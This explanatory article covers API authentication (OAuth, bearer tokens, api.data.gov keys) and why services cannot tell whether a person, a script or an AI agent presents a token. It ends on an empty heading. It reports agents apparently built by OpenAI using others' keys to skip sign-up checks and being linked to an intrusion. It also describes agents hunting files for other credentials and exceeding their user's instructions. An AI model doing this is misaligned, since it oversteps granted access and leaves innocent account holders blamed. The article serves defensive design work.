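# AI agents acting through API credentials issued to people

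## What a service checks when an API request arrives

An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or actions from another. A calendar app uses an API to fetch appointments from a mail provider, and a shop's website uses one to charge a card. Most services that offer an API require callers to present a credential, such as a password, key or token, to gain access. Each credential belongs to an account holder, the person or organisation to whom the service issued it.

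AI agents now make such calls too. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. When an agent presents a person's credential, the service gives the agent whatever it would give that person, whether the person handed the credential over, the agent found it in a file, or somebody stole it. Services do this because they check requests in a way that engineers settled on around 2012, well before AI agents came into use.

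### An API call as text

A call over the web is a few lines of text. A program that wants next week's entries from a calendar service might send this, with an invented address and token:

```
GET /v1/calendars/work/events?from=2026-12-07 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.calendar.example
Authorization: Bearer tq7_Zx41-demo-Lm08vWc
```

The first line of the request contains the method and the address. GET reads something, POST usually submits something new, and DELETE removes something. The second line names the server. The third contains the token, and the service decides whether to allow access based on that line alone.

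The usual rules for deciding whether to accept an API request come from OAuth, a set of standards that let an account holder give one program limited access to an account on another service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the core standard, requires the receiving service to validate the token and to check that it has not expired and covers what is requested. It leaves the method of validation to the service's builders.

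The service checks both whose credential this is (authentication) and what the credential permits (authorisation). Its error codes roughly separate the two. RFC 6750 (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard whose main title is also *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, assigns code 401 to a token that has expired or is otherwise invalid, and code 403 to a valid token that lacks the permissions the request needs. Confusingly, the official name of code 401 is "Unauthorized", although it concerns only authentication, according to the developers' reference page *401 Unauthorized*.

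A valid token links a request to an account and a set of permissions, but it does not show that the account holder is present. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) state in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft of the next version, that OAuth is an authorisation protocol and lacks the parts needed to authenticate a user. They add that many applications nevertheless look up the user behind a token and treat the result as proof of who is present, a practice the standard does not cover.

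### Passwords, cookies, keys and tokens

A password is the oldest kind of credential, and a program can send one as easily as a person can type it. A password usually gives access to the whole account.

Session cookies let people type their password once instead of on every page. After a login, the website gives the browser a long random string, which the browser sends back with each later request. A script that sends the same string will generally get the same pages.

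An API key is a string that a developer creates in their account settings and pastes into a program. Many keys work until somebody cancels them.

An OAuth access token comes from a more careful procedure, in which the account holder agrees to let a particular application do particular things. The application then sends the token in the same header line as the calendar token above. API keys can be sent there too, because Jones and Hardt wrote their rules to fit tokens "from any source".

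### One OAuth grant from start to finish

Before OAuth, people who wanted an outside application to use their account had to give it their password. Hardt lists the problems this caused. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and got far more access than it needed. The only way to cut off one application was to change the password, which cut off all of them. A break-in at any application exposed everything the password protected.

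OAuth puts a token in the password's place, and by 2025 it had become "the standard for API protection", in the words of Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*. Hardt's example is a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. In the most common form of the procedure, this happens:

1. The printing service sends her browser to the photo site's authorisation server, the machine that issues tokens. The link contains the printing service's identifier, the access it wants and the address to which the browser should return.
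2. She logs in at the authorisation server, which asks whether she agrees. The printing service never sees her password.
3. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the printing service with a one-time code. Hardt recommends a maximum life of ten minutes for it.
4. The printing service sends the code straight to the authorisation server, along with its own credentials if it has any. The server checks that it issued the code to this application and that the return address matches.
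5. The server replies with an access token.
6. The printing service puts the token in the header of an API call and asks the photo site for the pictures.

The woman takes part in steps 1 to 3, and the authorisation server checks the application in step 4. Neither the woman nor the application is checked again in step 6, when the data moves. Hardt and colleagues describe this as an advantage because the authorisation server applies the access policy once, when it creates the token, and afterwards the receiving service only has to validate the token. Hardt acknowledges a drawback in the security notes: the standard gives the receiving service no method to ensure that a token was issued to the application presenting it. If another program obtained the printing service's token, the photo site would receive a request just like the one in step 6.

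### Scope, expiry, refresh and revocation

At step 6, the service can enforce the limits attached to the token. A token's scope is the set of actions it permits. In OAuth, the scope is a list of words separated by spaces, and each authorisation server defines its own words. An application that only needs to view pictures can ask for a read-only scope, and its token will not let it change or delete anything. The authorisation server may grant less than the application asked for, but must then tell the application. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues advise giving each token the minimum scope its task requires. A narrow scope reduces the damage that the wrong holder can do, but it permits the same actions no matter who holds the token.

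Access tokens also expire. Jones and Hardt recommend a lifetime of one hour or less, and their sample reply from an authorisation server sets 3,600 seconds. To spare people from logging in every hour, the server may issue a refresh token along with the access token. The application sends the refresh token only to the authorisation server and gets a new access token in return, even if the account holder is absent. Hardt and colleagues mention one possible policy under which a refresh token remains valid as long as the application uses it at least once every seven days, so consenting once can allow automated access for as long as the software keeps running.

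Revocation means cancelling a token so that it no longer works. The account holder can often do this from a settings page that lists the connected applications. An application can also ask the server to cancel its own tokens, using the procedure in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013). How quickly revocation takes effect depends on the type of token. Some tokens are only reference numbers, which the receiving service looks up with the authorisation server on every call, so a cancelled token fails at the next lookup. Others contain the permissions themselves in protected form, so the receiving service can accept them without a lookup. Unless the two servers have another way to communicate, a token of this kind may keep working until it expires, even after the account holder has cancelled the refresh token behind it. Services usually limit this problem by giving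 access tokens short lives. An API key without an end date, however, works until someone notices a problem and cancels it.

### The bearer token and its warnings

The word "Bearer" in the header means that the credential is a bearer token. Jones and Hardt define this as a token that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as anyone else who has it, without having to prove that they hold a cryptographic key. Banknotes work the same way. The 2026 draft of OAuth 2.1 keeps the definition.

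The risk was plain to the people who wrote the standard. They put one duty above all the others: applications must not let tokens leak, because whoever receives a leaked token can use it. Their more specific advice follows from that:

- Callers must encrypt every request with TLS, the technology behind "https" addresses.
- Tokens should stay out of web addresses, which browsers and servers tend to record in histories and logs.
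- Applications must not keep tokens in cookies that a browser might send unencrypted.
- Servers should issue tokens that last an hour or less.
- Each token should name the service or services for which it is meant.

Nearly all of these precautions are meant to keep unauthorized parties from getting the token. The receiving service can inspect the token to enforce its lifetime and intended destination, but neither concerns who sent it. If the precautions fail, or if the account holder deliberately passes the token on, the standard gives the service nothing else to check. Later standards add tokens that work only when the sender proves it holds a secret key, and Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues recommend them.

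### Why engineers chose it

OAuth 1.0, an earlier version, required the application to sign every request with a secret. The developers' guide *Authentication and Signatures* attributes most failed attempts to build OAuth 1.0 software to these cryptographic requirements. Its sample request to Twitter needs seven header fields, including a timestamp and a signature. People who had been writing small Twitter scripts with just a username and password had to find and install special libraries, and Twitter put a signature generator on its developer site to help them. With a bearer token, the same kind of script only needs a single string pasted into one line.

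Large providers had another reason to replace signed requests with bearer tokens, because they usually issue credentials from one central system and answer API calls from others. *Performance at Scale*, a page of the same guide, explains that with signed requests, the machines answering calls needed access to each application's secret. With bearer tokens, the application uses its secret only to obtain the token, and any server that can validate the token can answer the call. Google adopted the new scheme before the standard was finished. Wansley (2011), in *Making auth easier*, announced experimental support for "OAuth 2.0 with bearer tokens" and promised developers that they could do more with less code.

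Eran Hammer, who had helped create OAuth 1.0 and edited the drafts of 2.0 for three years, resigned in June 2012 and took his name off the specification. The Register (2012) reported that he called 2.0 "a bad protocol". In an extract that Sporny (2012) circulated in *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell*, Hammer complained that the new version had dropped signatures and relied on TLS alone, which made its tokens "inherently less secure as specified".

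Hammer had a point about stolen tokens, because TLS protects a token crossing the network but not one stored in a file. Signatures would have stopped a thief who copied the token without the signing secret. The service still could not have used them to tell whether a person or a program was calling, since a program that holds both the token and the secret can sign requests too.

### People, organisations and software

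Many tokens belong to one person's account, like the one for the photographs, but others belong to an organisation. Okta's *What the Heck is OAuth* (2017) notes that the owner of the data in an OAuth exchange can be a company as well as an end user. A firm that buys access to a data service may get one key and put it into a dozen programs. The key then identifies the customer to bill, but not the employee or program that made a given call.

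Service accounts are a third arrangement, for software that runs without a person. OAuth supports this with the "client credentials" grant, in which a program presents its own credentials and gets a token for itself, without a login page or consent screen. Google introduced service accounts in March 2012 for traffic between servers, and SiliconANGLE (2012) reported that they used certificates instead of passwords.

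Many identity systems classify callers as people or machines by the procedure that produced the token. In *The Microservice Identity Crisis*, McCarty thinks that agents fit neither group, because an agent acts for a person without being that person. McCarty works for FusionAuth, which sells login software and so has an interest in the problem, but the classification does have this gap, because it is based on how the token was produced and an agent can use either kind.

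### What an agent adds to a script

Programs have called APIs with people's tokens for as long as tokens have existed. An ordinary script follows steps that a programmer set in advance, such as fetching the day's exchange rates at seven every morning and writing them to a spreadsheet. If the service returns a 401 error, the script stops or does whatever the programmer specified for that case.

An agent gets a goal, such as preparing a briefing on next week's meetings. The model chooses a call, reads the reply and chooses the next one. After a refusal, it can try a different address, look for the same information elsewhere, or search the files it can reach for another credential, even if nobody foresaw that step. Error messages can help it do this. Jones and Hardt allow a service to state in a 403 reply which scope the request would have needed, and to attach a plain-language explanation for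 developers. A script typically logs such text for someone to read later, whereas an agent can act on it at once.

A bearer token in the request header looks the same in all four patterns of agent use described in *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments*, by CrowdStrike, a company that sells security software. In interactive use, the person is at hand and can approve steps. In offline use, the person starts a task and leaves. Automated agents respond to other software or work through a queue, without a person starting each task. In what CrowdStrike calls transitive use, one agent calls on another to do part of the work. How much it matters that the token looks the same depends on how closely a person is following the work. CrowdStrike regards interactive use as only slightly different from a person using a browser, and argues that the agent's identity matters more for access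 decisions as the agent determines more of its own actions.

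## Checks for a human caller, and why a valid token passes them

Many websites try to keep automated visitors out or slow them down by asking for a name and email address, setting puzzles, sending codes to phones and requiring agreement to terms. Almost all of these checks run when someone opens an account, logs in or obtains a key. A program with the resulting token can then make thousands of calls without going through the checks again.

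Engineers separated the two stages on purpose. A calendar app that refreshes every few minutes would be useless if each refresh required a code from its owner's phone. *Session Management*, part of the login rules that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology writes for federal agencies, gives the related reason that people who must continually present their credentials find workarounds, which defeat the purpose of asking.

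### What each check establishes, and when

A person fills in a sign-up form once, when opening the account. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, requires a valid email address for an ordinary free account, but a real name is optional. If the service sends a confirmation message, a reply shows that somebody could read that mailbox on that day. Later API calls contain only the token, which the service uses to look up the account.

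A CAPTCHA is a test that people should pass and programs should fail. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, calls its versions challenges and says in *Challenges* that they verify whether a visitor is "a real human". To issue one, Cloudflare holds back the request and returns a web page that the visitor's browser has to display and run. An ordinary API program expects data and has no browser, so challenging every API call would shut out the programs that the API is meant to serve. Cloudflare therefore lets website owners put the test on their own pages and allow visitors who pass it to use all the site's API addresses without another challenge. Owners can still challenge every request to a sensitive address, such as the login. But if the test runs only on a page that a caller with a valid token never needs to visit, it would not stop that caller, even if no AI could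 solve it.

The federal login rules, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), have a similar limit. They add requirements to prevent automated attacks on enrolment, the stage at which people register, but state that they do not explicitly address authentication between machines or access to APIs on a user's behalf.

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone, and shows that whoever logged in had both. Websites can repeat the check when a login session expires, and NIST requires one limit on the session's total length and another on inactivity. A script that sends a request every few minutes can keep resetting the inactivity limit, but the overall limit eventually forces a new login. NIST warns that access tokens, and the refresh tokens that renew them, could stay valid long after the session has ended and the user has left.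 It forbids services from treating an access token as a sign that the user is present unless they have other signals.

Even when the login check runs, passing it may not show that a person was there. Dan Moore of the login-software company FusionAuth argues in an SC Media commentary, *Your AI agent can’t be authenticated by a password reset email*, that agents sent through login pages built for people leave records indistinguishable from those of human sessions.

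The npm registry, from which programmers download JavaScript packages, has had to reconcile multi-factor login with automation. Many software teams publish new versions through automated systems, with nobody present to enter a code, so npm offers a setting that lets a package accept either two-factor login or certain tokens. In November 2025, GitHub, which runs npm, made two-factor checks the default for new tokens that can change packages. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) also introduced a "Bypass 2FA" option for automated work, which is off by default.

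Besides publishing packages, an attacker with a leaked bypass token could take over an account, create more tokens and add a maintainer, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). Since July 2026, those three actions have required a person to pass a fresh two-factor check. GitHub also plans to stop bypass tokens from publishing directly, with a target date of January 2027. The tokens will still be able to read private packages and prepare a release for a maintainer to approve with a second factor.

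A provider can check for a human when a credential is used, at least for rare and consequential actions. Someone then has to be available each time, which may be acceptable for a software release but hardly for an API that answers a thousand requests an hour.

An account holder usually agrees to the provider's terms by ticking a box during sign-up. Those terms can include rules about tokens. GitHub, for example, forbids users to share tokens to exceed its rate limits. A provider can suspend an account when it discovers a breach. But if the token passes to somebody else, the service has no record of whether the new holder agreed to the terms, and it doesn't show them again before answering requests.

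Approval screens, such as the one in the photo-printing example, appear when an application asks for access. They establish that the account holder agreed to give that application a certain scope of access. The application does not have to show the screen again for later calls or token renewals.

Rate limits apply to every call. They cap the number of requests in a given period, and many services count requests by key. A limit can stop a program that calls too often, but it measures only how much traffic arrives under the key. An agent that stays below the limit passes, as does anyone else using the same key.

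### The identical-request argument

One can write the service's decision on each request as a function:

```
answer = f(token, content, records)
```

The token is the credential in the request. The content is everything else the caller writes in the request, including the address, parameters and other headers. The records are what the service already holds, such as whether the token has been revoked and how many calls have used it in the past hour.

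Suppose an account holder's script sends a request, and a stranger's agent sends the same token and the same content. If the service's records are also the same both times, it gives the same answer, because the token, the content and the records are its only inputs. The result cannot depend on who the caller is, or on whether the caller is a person, a script or an agent.

The records change over time. For example, if the first call uses the last request in the hourly allowance, the second will fail. But the stranger's agent would have succeeded if it had called first.

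If a person and an agent send the same token and content, no number of tests on those inputs will tell the two callers apart. The service needs another input that differs between them and that the agent cannot simply copy. A header line naming the software is not enough. A cooperative agent can use it to identify itself, but any other caller can write whatever name it likes.

Some services check the network address a request comes from, which is harder to fake. This check can expose a stranger calling from elsewhere, but not an agent running on the account holder's own computer. Other services monitor the timing and pattern of calls. The argument therefore applies only where the decision depends on the token, the content and the service's own records alone.

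### A free key from api.data.gov

The US government's api.data.gov issues keys for the APIs of many federal agencies and checks incoming calls before passing them on. *About api.data.gov* tells agencies that they don't need to change their own code. When a call reaches them through the service, they can "simply assume it's from a valid user".

To get a key, an applicant fills out a short form. The *Agency Manual* says that the default form asks for a first name, a last name, an email address and a description of how the applicant will use the APIs. It also uses reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service. An agency that places the form on its own website can remove the name fields, and a box for accepting terms appears only if the agency adds one. FAC's *API signup*, the page for a federal collection of audit reports, says that the key is free and requires a valid email address. The US Geological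 Survey (USGS), which uses the same keys for its water data, says it sends the key to the address the applicant provides.

Agencies can also create keys without the form. Their software can send an applicant's details to api.data.gov, using a special key with permission to create others. The sample request in the *Agency Manual* contains a name, an email address and a field called "terms_and_conditions" set to "true", but no CAPTCHA result. Here, api.data.gov relies on the agency's software to show the terms to a person.

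The applicant receives a 40-character key. The *Developer Manual* says that the key "uniquely identifies you" and gives access to the APIs of all participating agencies. According to the manual's list of general errors, the service refuses a call if the key is missing, invalid, disabled, not yet verified by email or not authorised for the API in question. It also refuses unencrypted connections, unknown addresses and calls over the rate limit. The list includes no error for a valid key used by someone it was not issued to.

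An agent that has somebody else's key can therefore skip the form and its reCAPTCHA. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents apparently built by OpenAI did this to fetch FBI crime statistics.

The default limit is 1,000 requests an hour for each key, although agencies can set their own. Suppose a researcher puts her key into a script, which makes 400 calls in an hour. In the same hour, an agent she has given the key to makes 350, and a stranger who found the key in her published code makes 250. The service has now counted 1,000 calls, so the next one fails with code 429, "Too Many Requests", whichever caller sends it. Calls can resume as the earlier ones pass out of the one-hour window.

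Each reply from the service includes the number of requests remaining. The researcher might notice that this number is falling faster than her own use explains. The service has only the total, and 1,000 requests could have come from one caller or three.

A limit set per key can also give one person several allowances, the reverse of the first example, in which three callers shared one. In *Get an API key*, USGS allows people to sign up for several keys with one email address and recommends doing so, for instance to keep test programs separate from live ones. At the default limit of 1,000 calls an hour per key, someone with three keys can make 3,000.

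For keys that many people share openly, api.data.gov counts requests by network address instead. Its documentation examples use a public key, DEMO_KEY, which allows each address 30 requests an hour and 50 a day. Agencies can apply the same method to a key built into a mobile app. The *Agency Manual* explains that with a limit of 100 requests an hour for each address, one key could serve ten users or 10,000. It cautions that many people in a company may share one address, so this method does not count people either.

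Agencies can also restrict a key to calls from particular websites. The service checks the Referer header, in which a browser names the page that led to the request. A program that isn't a browser can write the expected name into that header. For the keys used in sign-up forms, the manual describes the restriction as a way to prevent "casual/accidental reuse".

By default, api.data.gov closely fits the argument. Its optional IP address limits use information from outside the request, but they cap how many calls an address can make and don't check whether the caller is the account holder.

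### The objection that APIs were made for programs

API developers may find this odd, because an agent can hardly be mistaken for a human caller if the service never expected one. APIs have always been meant for programs to call. The *Developer Manual* demonstrates its keys with terminal commands, and nobody at api.data.gov expects a researcher to type 1,000 requests an hour by hand.

Although programs send the requests, providers tend to assume that an identifiable person or organisation stands behind the program, has accepted the terms and can be reached. GitHub's terms of service, which took effect in April 2026, state that "You must be a human to create an Account" and prohibit registration by bots. They allow "machine accounts", which exist only to perform automated tasks, but an individual human must set up each one, accept the terms on its behalf and provide a valid email address.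 Several people may direct what a machine account does, but its owner remains responsible for its actions.

GitHub applies the same principle to other accounts. The account holder is responsible for all activity under the account, even when somebody else posts the content. If an account makes too many API requests, GitHub says it will make a reasonable attempt to warn the user by email before suspending access.

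The people who run api.data.gov also rely on being able to reach the key holder. When an agency plans to close an API, the *Agency Manual* advises it to email the holders of keys used to call that API in the past three to six months. When someone asks to disable a key, staff should preferably get an email containing the full key from the address on file. In practice, the "identifiable person" may be little more than a working email address, but the agency can send questions or warnings to it.

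A request "looks human" to a service in the sense that the service attributes it to a person. When the researcher runs her own agent with her key, the attribution is sound, because she signed up and the agency can write to her if the agent causes trouble. If a stranger's agent uses her key, the agency's warning will go to her instead of the agent's operator, and she may know nothing about the calls.

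The objection still partly holds where the provider has little reason to care who is calling. USGS says its rate limits let people download data without slowing the service for others. For that purpose, the amount of traffic a key produces matters more than whose program produced it. The data is public, and anyone with an email address can get a key. A token that opens a private mailbox or permits payments is different, because the provider decides whether to answer based on the account holder's right to see the data or spend the money.

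The objection is strongest for service accounts, which providers issue to software. The provider expects an automated caller, so an agent that uses such an account does not pass for a person. The account can still identify the wrong program, however. If a company lets an agent use the credential of its nightly backup job, the service will correctly treat the caller as software but wrongly attribute the agent's requests to the backup job. For this reason, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Why M2M Authentication and API Security Must Work Together* argues that an agent able to call APIs needs its own identity.

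## Three things the service cannot tell from the token

Suppose a calendar service receives a valid token with a request to delete a meeting. Its log might then contain this line, with invented details:

```
2026-12-07T14:02:11Z user=dana@example.com app=calsync DELETE /events/884 200
```

The code 200 means the request succeeded. The token shows that the call falls under Dana's account, that the authorisation server issued the token to an app called CalSync, and that the scope covers deletions. It does not show whether the request is automated, which agent made it or who authorised it. Other parts of a request contain hints, but how far the service can trust them depends on who filled them in.

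### Whether the request is automated

Every API call comes from a program, so "automated" here means no person chose this call. Dana may have clicked delete in CalSync, or an agent may have decided the meeting was unnecessary.

The service can check the User-Agent header, in which the calling software gives its name and version. The term "user agent" is older than AI agents and covers any program that acts for a user, such as a browser. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker can mimic an AI system's name in an API request. Leaving the name out is just as easy. If the header contains an AI agent's name, the call is probably automated, since a person has little reason to pose as an agent, but the service learns almost nothing from a browser's name.

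A network address in a data centre suggests that a server sent the request, but ordinary scheduled scripts run on servers too.

Some tokens contain claims, which are statements that the authorisation server writes and signs, so a caller can't alter them unnoticed. Claims could show that a program obtained the token for itself, through the client credentials procedure. But when Dana logs in and consents, the token describes her, and its claims are the same whether her app or an agent presents it.

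Without an answer, a service may block agents that its customers want, or admit agents it knows nothing about. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports figures from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. Arkose classified 77.4% of AI agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions by known bots. But 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. These percentages depend on how Arkose classifies visitors, but if they are roughly right, a service that blocked every agent would mostly turn away legitimate ones.

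### Which agent made it

An OAuth client ID is a string that identifies an application to an authorisation server. The server can copy it into the token as a claim, which is how the calendar service identifies CalSync. This claim is more reliable than a User-Agent header because the server fills it in. But if an agent copies the token out of CalSync's files and uses it, the log will still show CalSync.

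Even when an agent obtains its own token, the client ID may reveal little. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls a client ID "uninformative" and notes that it doesn't distinguish agents from traditional software. Some systems also let any program register itself and receive an ID immediately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way to connect AI models to tools, took this approach to grow quickly. South warns that this kind of registration produces large numbers of anonymous clients, with no link to a real developer or organisation. An ID from one authorisation server also means nothing at another (*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, 2025). An ordinary API key may have no client ID.

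The meaning of "which agent" is also somewhat unclear. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains OAuth, about whether a client ID refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If ten thousand people use the same assistant under one client ID, the service can't tell whose copy is misbehaving. An agent may also start subagents to do parts of its task.

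*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model, the configured agent and the running process. The model is the trained system, which many products may share. The configured agent adds instructions and tools, and the same configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. A service that wants to stop one faulty process would gain little from learning the name of the model. Operators can publish an "agent card" that describes an agent's skills and login requirements, but Otsuka and colleagues note that a malicious operator can publish any card it likes.

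Chan and colleagues give the example of a user's agent that malfunctions and begins to spam discussion forums and send malformed requests to other services. Each service can revoke the agent's token and perhaps block its network address, but the agent can move on to new services. Because it uses a different token at each one, the services have no shared identifier under which to report it.

### Who authorised it

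In many tokens, a claim named "sub", short for subject, identifies the account. The authorisation server sets both this claim and the scope, so the service can normally rely on them, but neither shows whether Dana wanted the meeting deleted.

She may have allowed CalSync to edit her calendar without allowing an agent to use CalSync's token. Or she may have allowed the agent to use it, but only to list her meetings. The service receives a scope such as "calendar.write", but not the conversation in which she told the agent what to do. Flanagan describes an agent that books a trip over its user's budget, or buys something its user told it not to buy. In both cases the token could be valid and its scope could permit the purchase.

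Better authentication would not close this gap. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a perfectly authenticated agent can still act outside its mandate a moment later. Malicious text in a web page may redirect it, or the model may call the wrong tool.

A company's agent may also take instructions from several people. South notes that no popular protocol supports agents shared by a team whose members have different permissions. If such an agent works in a chat channel and uses one employee's token, the "sub" claim identifies that employee even when a colleague gave the instruction.

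"Who authorised it" can also mean who is responsible for the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to a responsible human, from delegation, which gives the agent a right to act for a limited time. The owner may not be the person who delegates. If Dana asks an agent run by her employer to manage her calendar, she grants the access, but a token that names only her does not show that her employer runs the agent.

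### Four callers with the same log entry

The line in the calendar service's log fits at least four callers:

| Caller using the token | Did Dana approve the deletion? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, clicking "delete" in CalSync | Yes | None |
| An agent that Dana asked to cancel the meeting | Yes | None, unless the service has separate rules for agents |
| An agent that Dana asked only to list her meetings | No, but she gave the agent access | Restore the meeting, stop the agent and limit it to reading |
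| A stranger's agent that found the token in public code | No, and she doesn't know about the agent | Revoke the token, review other calls made with it and look for the operator |

A service that records more than this line may catch some cases, such as the stranger's agent if it uses an unfamiliar network address or a revealing User-Agent header. But the agent that obeys Dana and the one that exceeds her instructions can be the same software, on the same computer, with the same token. They differ only in what she told them, so even a complete record of the requests would not show which is which.

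A wrong guess can harm Dana. If the service treats every unexpected deletion as theft, it will lock her out when she deletes a meeting herself. If it assumes she approved everything, the stranger keeps access to her calendar. If it mistakes her overreaching agent for a thief and only replaces the token, she may give the new token to the same agent, with the same permissions, and lose another meeting.

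### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) set the standard terms for the alternatives, impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, party A receives the rights of party B within a defined context and "is indistinguishable from B in that context". Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity, and the service can see that A represents B.

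An agent that borrows Dana's token with her consent "impersonates" her in the technical sense, which does not require deceit. An organisation may choose impersonation, for example so that one of its servers can call another on a user's behalf, and may limit its scope or duration.

Under impersonation, the claims in Dana's token might look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "https://api.calendar.example",
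  "scope": "calendar.write",
  "sub": "dana@example.com"
}
```

The "aud" claim, short for audience, identifies the service that should accept the token. A real token would usually contain an issuer and an expiry time as well. Under delegation, the token also identifies the party acting for Dana:

```
{
  "aud": "https://api.calendar.example",
  "scope": "calendar.write",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
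  "act": { "sub": "assistant-7@agents.example" }
}
```

The authorisation server can add the "act" claim, short for actor, when it exchanges one token for another. The calendar service could then record both names in its log, and refuse calls from assistant-7 while still accepting those from Dana's own apps.

Even with the extra claim, the service might not be able to tell whether the actor is a person or software. In one of the sample tokens that Jones and colleagues provide, the actor is "admin@example.com", which could well be a human administrator. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposed addition to OAuth, notes that existing standards offer no consistent way to classify actors by type. The claim also doesn't show what Dana told the assistant to do. If the token is a bearer token and somebody steals it, the thief's calls will appear under the names of both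 Dana and assistant-7.

Delegation would still be a large improvement on common practice. South writes that services often log an agent's API call "indistinguishably from an action taken directly by the user". Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let them inherit credentials made for people.

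### An incident under the wrong name

Suppose the stranger's agent uses Dana's token to send hundreds of calendar invitations containing advertisements. Recipients complain, and the service searches its log. Every invitation appears under Dana's account, so the service writes to Dana.

Dana answers that she didn't send them. A guilty account holder might say the same, and she can't use the log to prove it. The terms may make her responsible anyway, as GitHub's do. Chan and colleagues see a similar danger in any identification system that attackers can fool, because innocent users may be falsely accused and lack the resources or expertise to point out the system's flaws. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

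Companies have the same difficulty with their own agents. Stojan also reports a February 2026 Arkose survey of 300 enterprise leaders, in which only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

The service's quickest remedy is to revoke the token, but this also stops every other program that uses it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a favourable case, in which a thief takes an employee's laptop and the IT department cancels her access token without disturbing her colleagues. If she had used the same token in her own scripts, they would stop working too. A company that runs a dozen programs on one key would lose all twelve until somebody installed a new key in each. It would therefore have a reason to delay revoking the key, and a stranger's agent using that key could keep working in the meantime.

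*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a more selective method, a system called VERA that treats each grant of authority as a link in a network. An administrator can cut one link, and a shared agent remains available as long as another independent chain of permission leads to it. A service can't do this when several callers share one bearer token, because there are no separate links to cut.

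Revoking the token also doesn't identify the operator. The service has Dana's email address but not the stranger's. It can trace the network address through an internet provider, although Chan and colleagues note that this takes extra time and may require a warrant. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026. OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion only on 20 July, partly by matching credentials.

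### The argument for agent identifiers

Before agents were in wide use, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024) proposed addressing this with identifiers that show "whether and which AI agents are involved" in an interaction. In an API request, the identifier could be a header. It could come with an "agent card" listing test results for the underlying system, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people or companies behind it. A regulator that received reports of a financial scam could look up the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

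A plain header would have the same weakness as the User-Agent string, because any caller could copy it. *IDs for AI Systems*, published in June 2024, addresses this problem. It assigns an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one chat session with one user, and lists four conditions for relying on that ID: it has not been altered in transit, its stated author is the real one, it belongs to the instance that presents it, and the recipient trusts its author.

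Encryption can protect an ID in transit, and a digital signature can show who created it, but neither prevents an attacker from attaching somebody else's genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues call this instance spoofing, and suggest defending against it by cryptographically binding the ID to the particular output it accompanies. A copied bearer token creates the same problem.

With a reliable ID, the spamming agent in their earlier example would be easier to stop. Several services could report the same ID to the company running the agent, which could shut it down and tell the user. This depends on the operator's cooperation, and someone who runs an agent on stolen tokens has no reason to attach an honest ID and can run the agent independently to avoid companies that require one. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could demand IDs for consequential actions such as large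 payments, but they recommend only limited experiments and would still let agents without IDs use services.

Later work deals with copying and theft. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving every copy of an agent its own ID from the moment it splits from the original. Enforcing this is harder because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, anybody can duplicate a model or an API key without leaving a cryptographic difference between the copies. They say only a tie to particular hardware could guarantee that an instance is unique. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says IDs should help with responding to incidents and acting against a single harmful agent, but that attackers could steal IDs too.

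*How to Count AIs* proposes legal entities called A-corps that sign every action with a key, so that investigators can trace the action to a responsible human without deciding whether two copies are the same agent. That would help when an agent exceeds its instructions, but if the key were stolen, they would trace the action to the victim of the theft.

The field is still small. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, places only two papers in its category for identity and credential delegation. One shows formally that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it. Standards work is also at an early stage. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (May 2026) asked the IETF for a session on the subject, arguing that accountability is much harder to establish when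 agents act across many services. Flanagan reports that the session took place at the IETF's San Francisco meeting.

Flanagan's main worry is privacy. A log of visits to airline websites shows that someone may be planning a trip, but an agent's instructions could also reveal that the traveller has a medical condition and is flying to a job interview without their employer's knowledge. If every service saw the same agent ID, the services could combine their records into a detailed picture of its user. Chan, Ezell and colleagues had the same concern in 2024 and advised collecting more information only as the risk of the activity rises.

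A service may not need to answer all three questions at once. Flanagan points out that it can confirm that an agent is authorized to do something without learning who authorized it. The calendar service, for example, could accept proof that someone entitled to edit the calendar had approved the deletion. South describes cryptographic methods that allow such limited proofs, but considers fitting them into existing identity standards and legal requirements a significant challenge.

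## How tokens issued to people come into agents' hands

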